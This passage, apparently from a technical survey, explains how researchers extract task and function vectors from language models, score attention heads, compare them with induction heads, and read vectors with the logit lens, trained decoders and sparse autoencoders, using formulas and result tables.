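For the query "a", the answer is "b" under the task in the demonstrations and "A" under the task in the vector. The model gave the vector's answer about three-quarters of the time. Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the vector and largely ignores the demonstrations. They suggest the demonstrations may still have some influence, which would help explain why accuracy on task B is a little low.

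The three pairs are not equally informative. In the second pair, the patch might have worked just by erasing task A and letting the model return to its default, because the LLaMA models already gave the first item in a list 77–96% of the time without any examples or vector. A vector for the last item would be a harder test, since the same models gave the last item at most 7% of the time by default. The first pair doesn't have this problem, because none of the models converted letters to uppercase without help. A vector that conveyed only "answer with a capital letter" also wouldn't determine which letter to choose. The third pair has the highest accuracy, but its task requires little beyond answering with an "-ing" form.

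The test shows that the layers after $L$ do not restore task A once the patch has overwritten it. This fits the two-step account, since we would expect it if the model does most of its processing of the demonstrations before layer $L$. But even with more pairs, the test would not show that the arrow's hidden state contains everything those earlier layers extracted. Later work raises broader doubts about what a patch at one layer can establish.

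### How the procedure goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to patch at the wrong layer. If the layer is too early, the outputs resemble zero-shot outputs, and if it is too late, the model tends to repeat the dummy's answer. Failure at one layer is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a task vector.

Extracted vectors fail in late layers partly because the hidden state there is not a suitable task vector, though having too few layers left to apply a rule may also contribute. The evidence comes from *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025). On Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracy of vectors extracted by Hendel's method fell severely beyond a certain depth. Yang, Cho and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a vector for each layer directly, so that adding it made the correct answers more likely. These vectors also worked less well in later layers, but they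 kept a useful level of accuracy, which shows that late layers can use a suitable vector. The trained vectors are weaker evidence about in-context learning itself, because training on labelled queries could put information into them that the model never extracts from a prompt.

A task vector's score is also hard to interpret when the model can already do the task without examples. LLaMA 30B, for example, scores 98% with a vector at giving the first item in a list, but it scores 96% without one. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) therefore plots each task's gain over the zero-shot score and its remaining deficit against the few-shot score. A useful vector produces a large gain and leaves a small deficit, while an easy task shows little of either.

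The third failure is harder to detect because the vector raises accuracy while conveying only the type of output. Suppose a model never answers "positive" or "negative" when it sees a film review alone, but answers correctly 90% of the time after examples. If a vector only made those two words likely and the model guessed between them, accuracy would rise from 0% to 50%. The recovered share would be 56%, even though the vector did not help the model tell good reviews from bad ones.

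One sign of this is that the answers have the right form but are wrong. Tikhonov and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 3,096 tasks and had another language model grade the answers from 0 to 10, separately for format and correctness. With task vectors, the format score was consistently higher than the correctness score. Format is usually easier to get right, though, so the gap is informative only when compared with the gap in few-shot runs.

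For classification, the model's raw scores for each word allow a more precise check. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, use two measures. If $z_j$ is the score for word $j$, $Y$ is the set of labels, $y$ is the correct label and $\bar{y}$ the incorrect one, these are

$$M_1 = \log\sum_{j \in Y} e^{z_j} - \log\sum_{k \notin Y} e^{z_k}, \qquad M_2 = z_y - z_{\bar{y}}$$

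$M_1$ measures how strongly the model favours the labels over all other words, and $M_2$ measures how strongly it favours the correct label over the incorrect one. A vector that conveys only the output type changes $M_1$ and leaves $M_2$ almost unchanged. Horiba and colleagues produced this pattern on two binary tasks by isolating the part of a task vector that favours all the labels equally. They caution that separating these effects on the output does not isolate the internal processes of task recognition and task learning.

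### Limits and later tests

Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple and harder ones, such as arithmetic reasoning, may need more than one vector. They also leave open whether the results extend to answers of several tokens, and do not explain how the model forms or uses the vector. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that the same kind of patch matched few-shot accuracy on a knowledge task but stayed near chance on a categorisation task.

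The largest test on newer models is *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), which applied several steering methods to up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. For task vectors, it used 11 tasks, most of them translation, and tried every layer. Even at the best layer, the vector reached 90% of the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt for only 35% of model and task combinations, and half of that accuracy for 69%. In Hendel's original experiments, the vector reached the 90% mark on 10 of 18 tasks with LLaMA 13B, so those results were better but also uneven.

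GPT-J again did reasonably well on all the tasks, while Qwen2 7B failed on many of them. The method worked decently on all seven models with at least 13 billion weights, which suggests that it isn't limited to the small models of 2023. Models given further training, such as instruction tuning, mostly did no better than their base versions. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, so a layer that works for one model is a poor predictor of which layer will work for another.

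## Extracting a function vector from selected attention heads

Much of the hidden state at the final arrow may have nothing to do with the task, so Todd and colleagues looked for a vector that carries less unrelated information. They first tried a method close to Hendel's, averaging GPT-J's hidden state at the last token over many antonym prompts and adding the average to a zero-shot run. At layer 12, this gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. They then narrowed the search to attention heads, since only heads can bring information from the demonstrations to the last token. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the few heads that affect the answer most.

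### How the method scores heads

GPT-J has 448 attention heads, 16 in each of its 28 layers. To score a head, Todd and colleagues ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, replaced the head's output with its average output on correctly labeled prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

1. For a task $t$, run the model on a set $P_t$ of few-shot prompts that it answers correctly, and average the output of each head $j$ in each layer $\ell$ at the last token:

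$$\bar{a}^t_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

2. Run the model on a shuffled-label prompt $\tilde{p}$ and record the probability $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ of the correct answer $y$.
3. Run the same prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average. The change in probability is the head's causal indirect effect:

$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^t_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

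4. Average this effect over the shuffled prompts $\tilde{P}_t$ of each task and then over all tasks $\mathcal{T}$, to get the average indirect effect:

$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \text{mean}_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\;\Big(\text{mean}_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t}\;\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p})\Big)$$

5. Take the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the highest scores and add up their average outputs for the task:

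$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^t_{\ell j}$$

Suppose the model gives "small" a probability of 0.30 on a shuffled prompt, and inserting one head's average output raises this to 0.36. The head's causal indirect effect on that prompt is 0.06. It is called "indirect" because it is the part of the demonstrations' influence that passes through this head.

Todd and colleagues used the top 10 heads in GPT-J, 20 in Llama 2 7B, 50 in both Llama 2 13B and GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights), and 100 in Llama 2 70B, or about 2% of that model's 5,120 heads. Because the score is an average over tasks, every task uses the same heads, and only the heads' average outputs differ. In GPT-J, most of the 10 heads are in early-middle layers and attend mainly to the outputs in the demonstrations.

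With shuffled-label prompts as the baseline, a head that supplies only the format or the kind of word should score close to zero, because the shuffled prompts already provide those. But the baseline affects only how heads are ranked. A selected head's average output can still contain information about the format, and all of it goes into the vector.

The ranking is also less reliable when the model can guess the answer despite the corrupted labels. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) found that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, still gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.35 for antonyms, compared with 0.04 for English-to-French translation. Heads therefore had less room to raise that probability on the antonym prompts, and their scores were noisier.

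### How well the vector works

Todd and colleagues added each vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the model. The first three rows below are averages over their six main tasks.

| Model | Shuffled labels | With function vector | Zero-shot | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
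| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| GPT-J, 34 other tasks | – | 80.4% | – | 46.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, 34 other tasks | – | 93.0% | – | 74.2% |

Todd and colleagues kept only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so each percentage is the share of those queries that the model also answers correctly with the vector. If a model answered 60% of all queries correctly with demonstrations, a score of 57.5% would mean that it answered at least 34.5% of all queries correctly with the vector. The filter also excludes any query that the model answers correctly with the vector but not with demonstrations. They report that including the other queries gives similar results.

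The recovered share on zero-shot prompts is 55% for GPT-J and 82% for Llama 2 70B. GPT-J's share rises to 85% against the shuffled-label baseline. A shuffled prompt already supplies the format and the type of answer, yet adding the vector more than doubles accuracy, which is good evidence that the vector conveys more than these. The higher share also suggests that GPT-J falls short on zero-shot prompts partly because they lack the context that a list of examples provides, even when the labels are wrong.

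Adding the average of whole hidden states did much worse, bringing GPT-J to 79.5% on shuffled prompts but only 9.5% on zero-shot ones. This shows that a function vector is much better suited to being added, but not that Hendel's vectors contain less information about the task. Hendel and colleagues replaced the hidden state and searched for the best layer, whereas this comparison adds to it at a preset depth. Adding one whole hidden state to another also doubles whatever the two have in common, which may disrupt the later layers.

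### Adding and subtracting tasks

If a function vector represents a task, arithmetic on vectors might produce new tasks. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". The task First-Copy requires the answer "Italy", First-Capital requires "Rome", and Last-Copy requires "France". They then built a vector for Last-Capital, whose answer is "Paris", without using any demonstrations of it:

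$$v_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

Subtracting First-Copy from First-Capital should leave the change from copying a country to naming its capital. Adding that difference to Last-Copy should apply the change to the last item. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on all available queries.

| Task on the last item | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
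|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The composed vector's most striking success is on the capital task. A vector that only made GPT-J name the capital of an arbitrary country in a list of five would score about 20%, so the composed vector must also convey which item to use. It also does almost twice as well as ten demonstrations of the task, so GPT-J must already have been able to do the task, and ten examples often failed to bring that ability out. This fits task recognition better than task learning, and it means that few-shot accuracy is not an upper limit on what a vector can achieve.

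Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when the model selects a word and transforms it in separate operations. The failures are harder to interpret. A composed vector can be no better than the three vectors it is made from, so the 6% for French could mean that selection and translation are not separable, or only that the vector for translating the first item was weak. Past tense and plurals are also a problem for the whole method, since GPT-J does both tasks well from examples but badly with either kind of vector.

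### Function-vector heads against induction heads

The heads used to build a function vector attend to the outputs of earlier demonstrations. Induction heads often do the same, so the two groups could be the same heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two groups in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

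They gave each head two scores. For the induction score, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how much attention the head paid to the token that had followed the current one the first time. The function-vector score was the head's average causal indirect effect over 26 tasks. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. Yet the two scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

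Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, replacing each one's output with its average over the task data, and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks not used in the scoring. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. They then repeated the test while sparing the top 2% of the other group, because some heads score highly on both measures. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, but removing induction heads had about as little effect as removing random heads in models with more than a billion weights. In the smallest model, the two groups had similar effects.

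The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt identified these heads by their effect on few-shot answers, which is also what the test measures, but identified induction heads by an attention pattern on random tokens. Testing on new tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The more robust finding is that larger models can lose many induction heads and still do these tasks, provided that they keep their function-vector heads.

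Olsson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion partly because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, though the difference shrank with size. The type of task matters too. In the classification experiments of *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025), removing induction heads usually did more harm than removing heads that attend to the previous token. Removing the previous-token heads did more harm when no demonstration had the same label as the query, which left induction heads no correct label to copy. In tasks such as antonyms and capitals, the demonstrations normally don't contain the query's answer either.

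The two groups also develop at different times. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy begins to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appear around step 16,000 and strengthen gradually until the end of training. Many of them start with high induction scores, which fall as their function-vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that made the opposite change.

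They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. These heads may instead come to do several jobs at once, which would lower their induction scores without removing the ability. Heads with little induction behaviour still proved important in the ablations, which is evidence against a version of this idea in which function-vector heads work by combining induction with something else. A direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

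The relative importance of induction heads and function-vector heads also depends on how a model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) compares ordinary models with up to 3 billion weights with two other designs, one that duplicates layers during training and one that applies the same layers repeatedly. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in both designs than in the ordinary model, although function-vector heads remained important.

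### Heads for recognising a task and heads for choosing the answer

An average indirect effect shows that a head makes the correct answer more likely, but not how. In sentiment classification, a head could do this by making both "positive" and "negative" more likely than other words, or by favouring the correct one. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) introduces a separate score for each effect.

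The output layer has a vector $w_y$ for each label $y$. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the label vectors, and $a$ a head's output at the last token. If $y$ is the correct label, the scores are

$$\text{recognition} = \|Pa\|, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{mean}_{y' \neq y}\; a \cdot (w_y - w_{y'})}{\|Pa\|}$$

A head has a high recognition score if it writes a lot in the directions of the labels, regardless of which label is correct. It has a high learning score if what it writes there points towards the correct label and away from the others.

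Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of each group, mainly in Llama 3 8B, and averaged the results over seven classification datasets with eight demonstrations per prompt. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30% but the share of valid labels fell by only about 10%, so the model still usually gave a valid label but more often chose the wrong one.

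The first of these results follows partly from the definition, since removing a head that writes the label words into the hidden state will naturally make those words less likely. The score also doesn't show that a "learning" head learns from the demonstrations. A head that pushes towards "positive" after a favourable review may be using only knowledge from training. Yang and colleagues tested this better by replacing the labels in the demonstrations with arbitrary symbols. Removing the learning heads still harmed performance, while removing the recognition heads had little effect. As in Pan's symbol tests, however, the model could still be attaching new names to a distinction it already knew.

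Induction heads resembled recognition heads more than learning heads. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked at about the top 20% for recognition but only the top 50% for learning. On these datasets, induction heads seem to contribute mainly by bringing over the set of possible labels from the prompt.

Yang and colleagues also built a task vector from each group of heads. On zero-shot classification prompts, vectors from recognition heads restored accuracy to about the few-shot level, while those from learning heads were less effective. They attribute the weaker effect to the model's failure to recognise the task without examples. Averaging may also contribute, because a learning head pushes towards "positive" on some prompts and "negative" on others, and these largely cancel in the average. Averaging over queries removes whatever depends on the query, so the same problem affects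 any function vector. When the task was to write a film review with a given sentiment, vectors from learning heads worked better than those from recognition heads.

### Choices that change the result

Scoring heads is expensive because each one needs its own run on every shuffled prompt. For GPT-J that means 448 runs per prompt, and for Llama 2 70B more than 5,000. A gradient gives a cheaper estimate:

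$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) \approx \nabla_{a_{\ell j}} f(\tilde{p})[y] \cdot \left(\bar{a}^t_{\ell j} - a_{\ell j}(\tilde{p})\right)$$

The gradient measures how fast the probability of the correct answer changes as the head's output changes, and the term in brackets is the change that patching would make to that output. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all heads. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ranks heads in this way. The estimate assumes that the effect is roughly linear between the two outputs, so the top-ranked heads are worth checking by patching.

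In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate method that corrects the gradients for distortions from nonlinear parts of the network. It processed about 500 times as many samples per minute as the original scoring and raised average accuracy by up to 19.4 percentage points. This is limited evidence about in-context learning, because they extracted their vectors from written instructions such as "Find the antonym", and their method requires someone to mark the words that define the task, which a list of demonstrations doesn't contain. The accuracy gain also disappeared when they chose separate heads for each task, but the speed gain remained.

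Accuracy also depends on where the vector is inserted. Todd and colleagues added the sum of their ten GPT-J heads' outputs at layer 9, but six of those heads are in later layers, including one in layer 24, according to the list in Adler and colleagues' paper. The sum therefore adds some outputs much earlier than the model would produce them. Each head's average output can instead be added at that head's own layer. Pham and colleagues found that this raised accuracy in all three of their models, by up to 15.6 points. In Gemma-2-2B, Adler and colleagues obtained an average of 57.0% this way and 44.2% with a single sum. Adding the outputs separately also removes the need to choose a layer.

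Researchers also choose how strongly to add the vector. Using Todd's ten heads in GPT-J at twice the normal strength, Adler and colleagues got the right past tense for essentially every held-out verb, whereas one of Todd's own zero-shot tests had given 19.7% accuracy. The prompts and word lists also differed, so strength may not explain the whole improvement, but the low score was evidently not proof that those heads lack the information.

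How best to choose the heads is less clear. Adler and colleagues ranked heads by how much each head's average output on a task's prompts differs from its typical output at a colon in ordinary text. This requires one run per prompt and no shuffled labels. On GPT-J, the new ranking shared four to seven heads with Todd's ten, depending on the task, and the resulting vectors worked equally well, while ten random heads scored 0–1%. On Gemma-2-2B, the two rankings shared only two or three heads out of ten. When each head's output was inserted at its own place, Todd's method did far better than the new one on capitals (90% against 20%) but far worse on translation (24% against 71%).

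Several different sets of heads can make a model do the same task, so finding a function vector that works does not show that its heads are the only ones involved. Choosing heads by a different property may also give a different set. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports almost no overlap between the heads with the largest causal effects and those whose outputs stay most similar when the prompt's format changes.

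Some heads work against the correct answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied three Pythia models on tasks in which a hidden rule assigns the label A or B to a pair of digits, for example according to whether their sum exceeds 7. Among the heads that responded to the demonstrated rule, Wang distinguished "writers", which support the correct label, from "cancellers", which suppress it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in all six combinations of model and task. On one task, removing both groups from the 410-million-parameter model left its average preference for the correct label unchanged, although removing either group alone had a clear effect. A group of heads can thus appear irrelevant because its members oppose each other. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect also risks including cancellers in the vector.

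The prompts used for extraction have to be chosen as carefully as the heads. *The imposters among us*, a forum post, describes vectors for moving a given number of months forward, extracted from prompts that contained only a few distinct months. The vectors were almost identical when extracted from separate halves of the data, and they tripled zero-shot accuracy. But they made the model name a month adjacent to the one in the query, regardless of how many months forward it was supposed to move. It helps to prevent this if the examples are varied and the test queries include cases where the intended rule and a simpler one give different answers.

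### When to prefer a function vector

A single hidden state is a better choice than a function vector for a first test of whether a model has a transferable representation of a task. Extracting it takes one run, and testing it takes one patched run per layer for each test query. It also includes the output of the feed-forward networks, which a function vector leaves out. However, a successful patch does not show which components were responsible.

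Function vectors are better for studying the attention heads themselves. The researcher can see which demonstrations the selected heads attend to, remove the heads to test whether the model relies on them, or compare them between tasks and stages of training. Function vectors are also better for combining tasks and for prompts with content the model still has to use, because the vector is added to the existing hidden state rather than replacing it.

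The extra work of extracting a function vector may not be worthwhile in small or untested models. Yin and Steinhardt found that function vectors restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffled labels in most of their models, but not in Pythia 2.8B. In GPT-2 small, Adler and colleagues' version of the country-to-capital vector made the model name a capital for all 120 held-out queries, but only one was correct.

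## Reading what a task vector contains

GPT-2 small's wrong capitals suggest that its vector conveyed little more than "a capital city". Steering results allow only such indirect guesses about a vector's content. Researchers have also tried to read the content directly, by translating vectors into words or splitting them into interpretable parts.

### The logit lens

The logit lens reads an internal vector as a ranking of vocabulary words. It sends the vector through the model's output layer, which normally receives only the final hidden state:

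1. Take a vector $h$ from inside the model.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size.
3. Multiply by the output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each vocabulary entry, to get a score for each word.
4. Rank the words by score, or convert the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h))$$

Suppose $h$ is (0, 3, 1) and the rows for "opposite", "small" and "big" are (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). If we leave out the normalisation, the scores are 4, 3 and 0, which give probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%.

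The lens can work on intermediate vectors because every layer adds to the same running sum. But the later layers have not yet processed these vectors, so information in a form that only those layers can use will not show up as sensible words.

Hendel and colleagues applied the lens to their task vectors. These are some of the highest-ranked words:

| Model | Task | Top six words |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | Country to capital | Paris, its, capital, central, Conc, cities |
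| LLaMA 13B | French to English | Mason, gram, immer, Santi, latin, utter |
| GPT-J | Present tense to "-ing" form | getting, storing, working, moving, playing, doing |
| Pythia 12B | French to English | in, and, m, d, a, or |

In the list of 20 words for LLaMA's translation vector, "English" comes ninth and "translate" sixteenth. Neither word was in the prompt, so Hendel and colleagues take their presence in the list as evidence that the vector carries information about the meaning of the task. This is suggestive, but "translate" is easy to spot when one already knows the task. A stricter test would be to have people guess the task from the list alone.

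More readable vectors do not always work better. Pythia's translation vector gives only letters and common short words, yet it raised accuracy from 14% to 68%, a recovered share of 82%. LLaMA's more readable vector for the same task raised accuracy from 25% to 54%, a recovered share of 62%.

### Rebuilding a vector from its words

Todd and colleagues found a similar mixture when they applied the lens to GPT-J's function vectors. Most of the top words were possible outputs of the task, such as past-tense verbs. The antonym vector gave words about reversal instead, and the French vector gave mostly fragments.

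They then tested whether the words account for the vector's effect. They kept only the 100 most likely words from each reading, used optimisation to find a new vector with the same reading, and added it to zero-shot runs. They repeated the procedure with the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 words.

| Task | Top words | Original vector | Rebuilt from 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
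| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | (mostly fragments) | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | received, changed, killed | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

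Past-tense verbs dominate the reading of the past-tense vector, but a vector rebuilt to favour those same verbs hardly works. The rebuilt vectors matched the intended readings almost perfectly, so a poor match does not explain the failures. The results rule out the simplest account of function vectors, that they work only by making their top words more likely.

The partial success with capitals may be because a model set to name a capital has only one sensible answer for the country in the query, whereas a model set to produce a plural noun can still choose a different noun. The apparent drop from 58.1% to 29.0% when more words were used is less meaningful, because both figures varied widely between runs.

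Even the vectors rebuilt from the whole vocabulary lost accuracy on every task. Two vectors can therefore have nearly the same reading but quite different effects. This may be because the final normalisation discards a vector's length, so a rebuilt vector can match the original's reading but act more or less strongly when added.

### Reading the answer is a different test

Both studies tested whether the task can be read from the vector. A separate question is whether the answer to a given query can be read from the model's hidden states. A vector averaged over many antonym prompts should not contain "small" in particular, but the hidden state at the end of "The opposite of big is" might.

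In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested both. The experiments used 12 tasks and six models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B). Each task had eight prompt templates, such as "The capital of France is". To make a vector, Nadaf averaged the last token's hidden state over prompts with five demonstrations and subtracted the average over prompts without any.

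For the second question, Nadaf applied the lens at every layer while the model processed a zero-shot prompt, with no vector added. A task counted as decodable if the first token of the correct answer was among the top ten tokens for more than 10% of queries at the best layer. It counted as steerable if adding the vector gave more than 10% accuracy.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
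| Answer readable with the lens | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable with the lens | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected steering to fail where the answer could not be read, and any exceptions to be answers that could be read but not steered. Only 3 of the 72 cases, all on Mistral models, were exceptions of that kind, while in 10 cases steering worked even though the answer could not be read. In the most striking of these, the vector brought Llama-3.1-8B to 88.0% on capitals with the best template and 66.5% on average over all eight, while the lens reading never exceeded 5.6%. The choice between the best template and the average matters more for another of the ten cases, naming the category a thing belongs to. Llama's best template reached 40% there, but the average was 8.5%, below the threshold for steering to count as working.

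The steering and reading figures come from different runs, which helps explain the gap between them. On capitals, Llama's highest lens reading came at the last layer, where the lens gives the model's next-token prediction. Without steering, the model named the capital on 8% of zero-shot prompts and 84% of prompts with five demonstrations, so it knew most of the capitals but usually continued the zero-shot prompts in some other way. The vector changed how the model continued, and a reading taken without the vector could not show that change.

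Nadaf also read the hidden states after adding the vector, which is a more relevant comparison. For Llama's capitals the reading still peaked at 7.8%. If that includes the last layer, it is hard to reconcile with 88% steering accuracy, because the reading there is the steered model's actual prediction. Differences in scoring probably explain the gap. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, whereas the lens test looked only for the answer's first token in the next position. An output that began "the city of Paris" would therefore count as a steering success but fail the lens test. The lens test may also have looked for the wrong version of a token, because a tokenizer can treat "Paris" with and without a leading space as different entries.

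In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, by contrast, steering raised the reading for the colours of objects from about 1% to about 92%. Nadaf proposes that vectors in Mistral write the answer into the hidden states, while those in Llama and Gemma redirect later computation without leaving a readable trace. This is possible, but the models may also differ in how they begin their answers. Even in Mistral, steering barely changed the reading for capitals.

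### Stronger decoders and the control for guessing

The lens can also miss an answer because the model stores it in a different form at intermediate layers. Nadaf first tried a version of the "tuned lens", which learns to rescale and shift each number in a hidden state before applying the output layer. This part of the analysis includes 14 unreadable cases rather than 10, and the correction made the answer readable in only one of them.

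Nadaf next trained a small two-layer neural network, the decoder, to predict the answer from unsteered hidden states, using 80% of each task's inputs for training and the rest for testing. A decoder can score well just by learning which answers are common, so Nadaf also trained a control network on the same hidden states, with the answers in its training data randomly reassigned among the inputs. An answer counted as decodable only if the decoder reached 10% accuracy and beat the control by at least 5 percentage points.

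| Model and task | Steering | Lens | Trained decoder | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, capital | 88% | 6% | 40% | 13% |
| Llama base, category | 40% | 2% | 44% | 18% |
| Llama instruct, first letter | 96% | 5% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemma instruct, first letter | 100% | 8% | 91% | 35% |
| Mistral instruct, capital | 54% | 6% | 12% | 1% |
| Llama base, first letter | 46% | 0% | 33% | 31% |
| Llama base, colour | 48% | 2% | 82% | 88% |
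| Gemma instruct, colour | 90% | 6% | 88% | 93% |
| Mistral instruct, colour | 88% | 7% | 88% | 99% |
| Mistral instruct, synonym | 44% | 9% | 5% | 4% |

The decoder passed in the first five cases, so the hidden states contained information about those answers that the lens missed. On the colour task, the decoder put the right colour in its top ten at least 82% of the time on all six models. But the control did even better on every model, so Nadaf would have reported six false positives without it.

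Nadaf treats the other five cases as the strongest evidence that steering can work where no decoder finds the answer. For colours, however, this result was almost certain because the task has only about eight of them. A list of ten answers can include nearly all the colours whatever the object is, so even a decoder that could tell a banana from a tomato could barely beat the control. Scoring only the top answer would be more informative.

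The synonym result is weak for a different reason. The decoder learned from only a few dozen words per task, and many of the test answers may never have appeared in its training data. It also missed answers that the ordinary lens found. For past tenses on the Llama base model, the decoder reached 6% and the lens 68%. The first-letter task on the same model is therefore the best candidate for an answer that the decoder should have found but didn't.

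Nadaf also found that the task mostly could not be read from the vector. On average, between 0.3% and 3.5% of the top 50 words for each vector were correct outputs of the task, depending on the model. Even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy gave fragments such as "deo" and "aday". The first-letter vector was a partial exception because it gave mostly single letters, though not the right ones for particular words.

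Todd and colleagues had found past-tense verbs and plural nouns for the same kinds of task. The extraction methods may explain the difference. Nadaf's templates name the task with wording such as "The past tense of", and subtracting the zero-shot average removes what that wording contributes. The remaining vector reflects only what the demonstrations add. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than answers. The results are consistent with this, but also with a vector that mainly makes the model answer immediately and briefly.

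### Splitting a vector into features

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the passages of text where it is most active.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) applied this tool to task vectors from Gemma 1 2B, a small Google model with 18 layers. Passing a task vector directly through the autoencoder gave too many features, most of them irrelevant, and the rebuilt vector worked less well than the original. One reason is that a task vector is an average over many prompts, while the autoencoder was trained on individual hidden states.

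They therefore "cleaned" the result. Starting from the autoencoder's feature weights $\theta$, they rebuilt the vector, added it to zero-shot prompts, and adjusted the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \|\theta\|_1$$

The first term is small when the steered model gives the correct answers a high probability. The second penalises large weights and pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Cleaning removed 50–80% of the active features in several models while preserving the vector's effect. *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*, a 2024 forum post on an earlier stage of the project, reports that cleaning typically reduced the number of features from about 100 to between 8 and 15 in Phi-3, a Microsoft model.

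Many of the remaining features are easy to interpret. One is active on "and" in phrases like "hot and cold", just before the second antonym. Another is active on the opening bracket in "la ciudad dorada (the golden city)", just before an English translation. Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. In few-shot prompts, about 90% of their activity falls on the arrows, where the model has to produce an answer. Tasks that involve translating from English share a general feature for switching to a foreign language, and separate features appear to specify the language.

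Adding a single execution feature at the arrow of a zero-shot prompt usually improved the model's predictions on one task and had little effect on unrelated tasks. The published summary makes the features look somewhat more selective than they were, because it sets small effects to zero and leaves out features that had little effect on any task.

Subtracting features from few-shot runs was much less selective. It often lowered accuracy on other tasks too, and subtracting features unrelated to the task also lowered accuracy substantially. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that steering alone may not be enough to analyse the mechanism. They had more success when they ranked features by their estimated effect on the answers and switched off the most important ones for a task, often several hundred. Accuracy then fell mostly on that task and closely related ones, such as other translation tasks.

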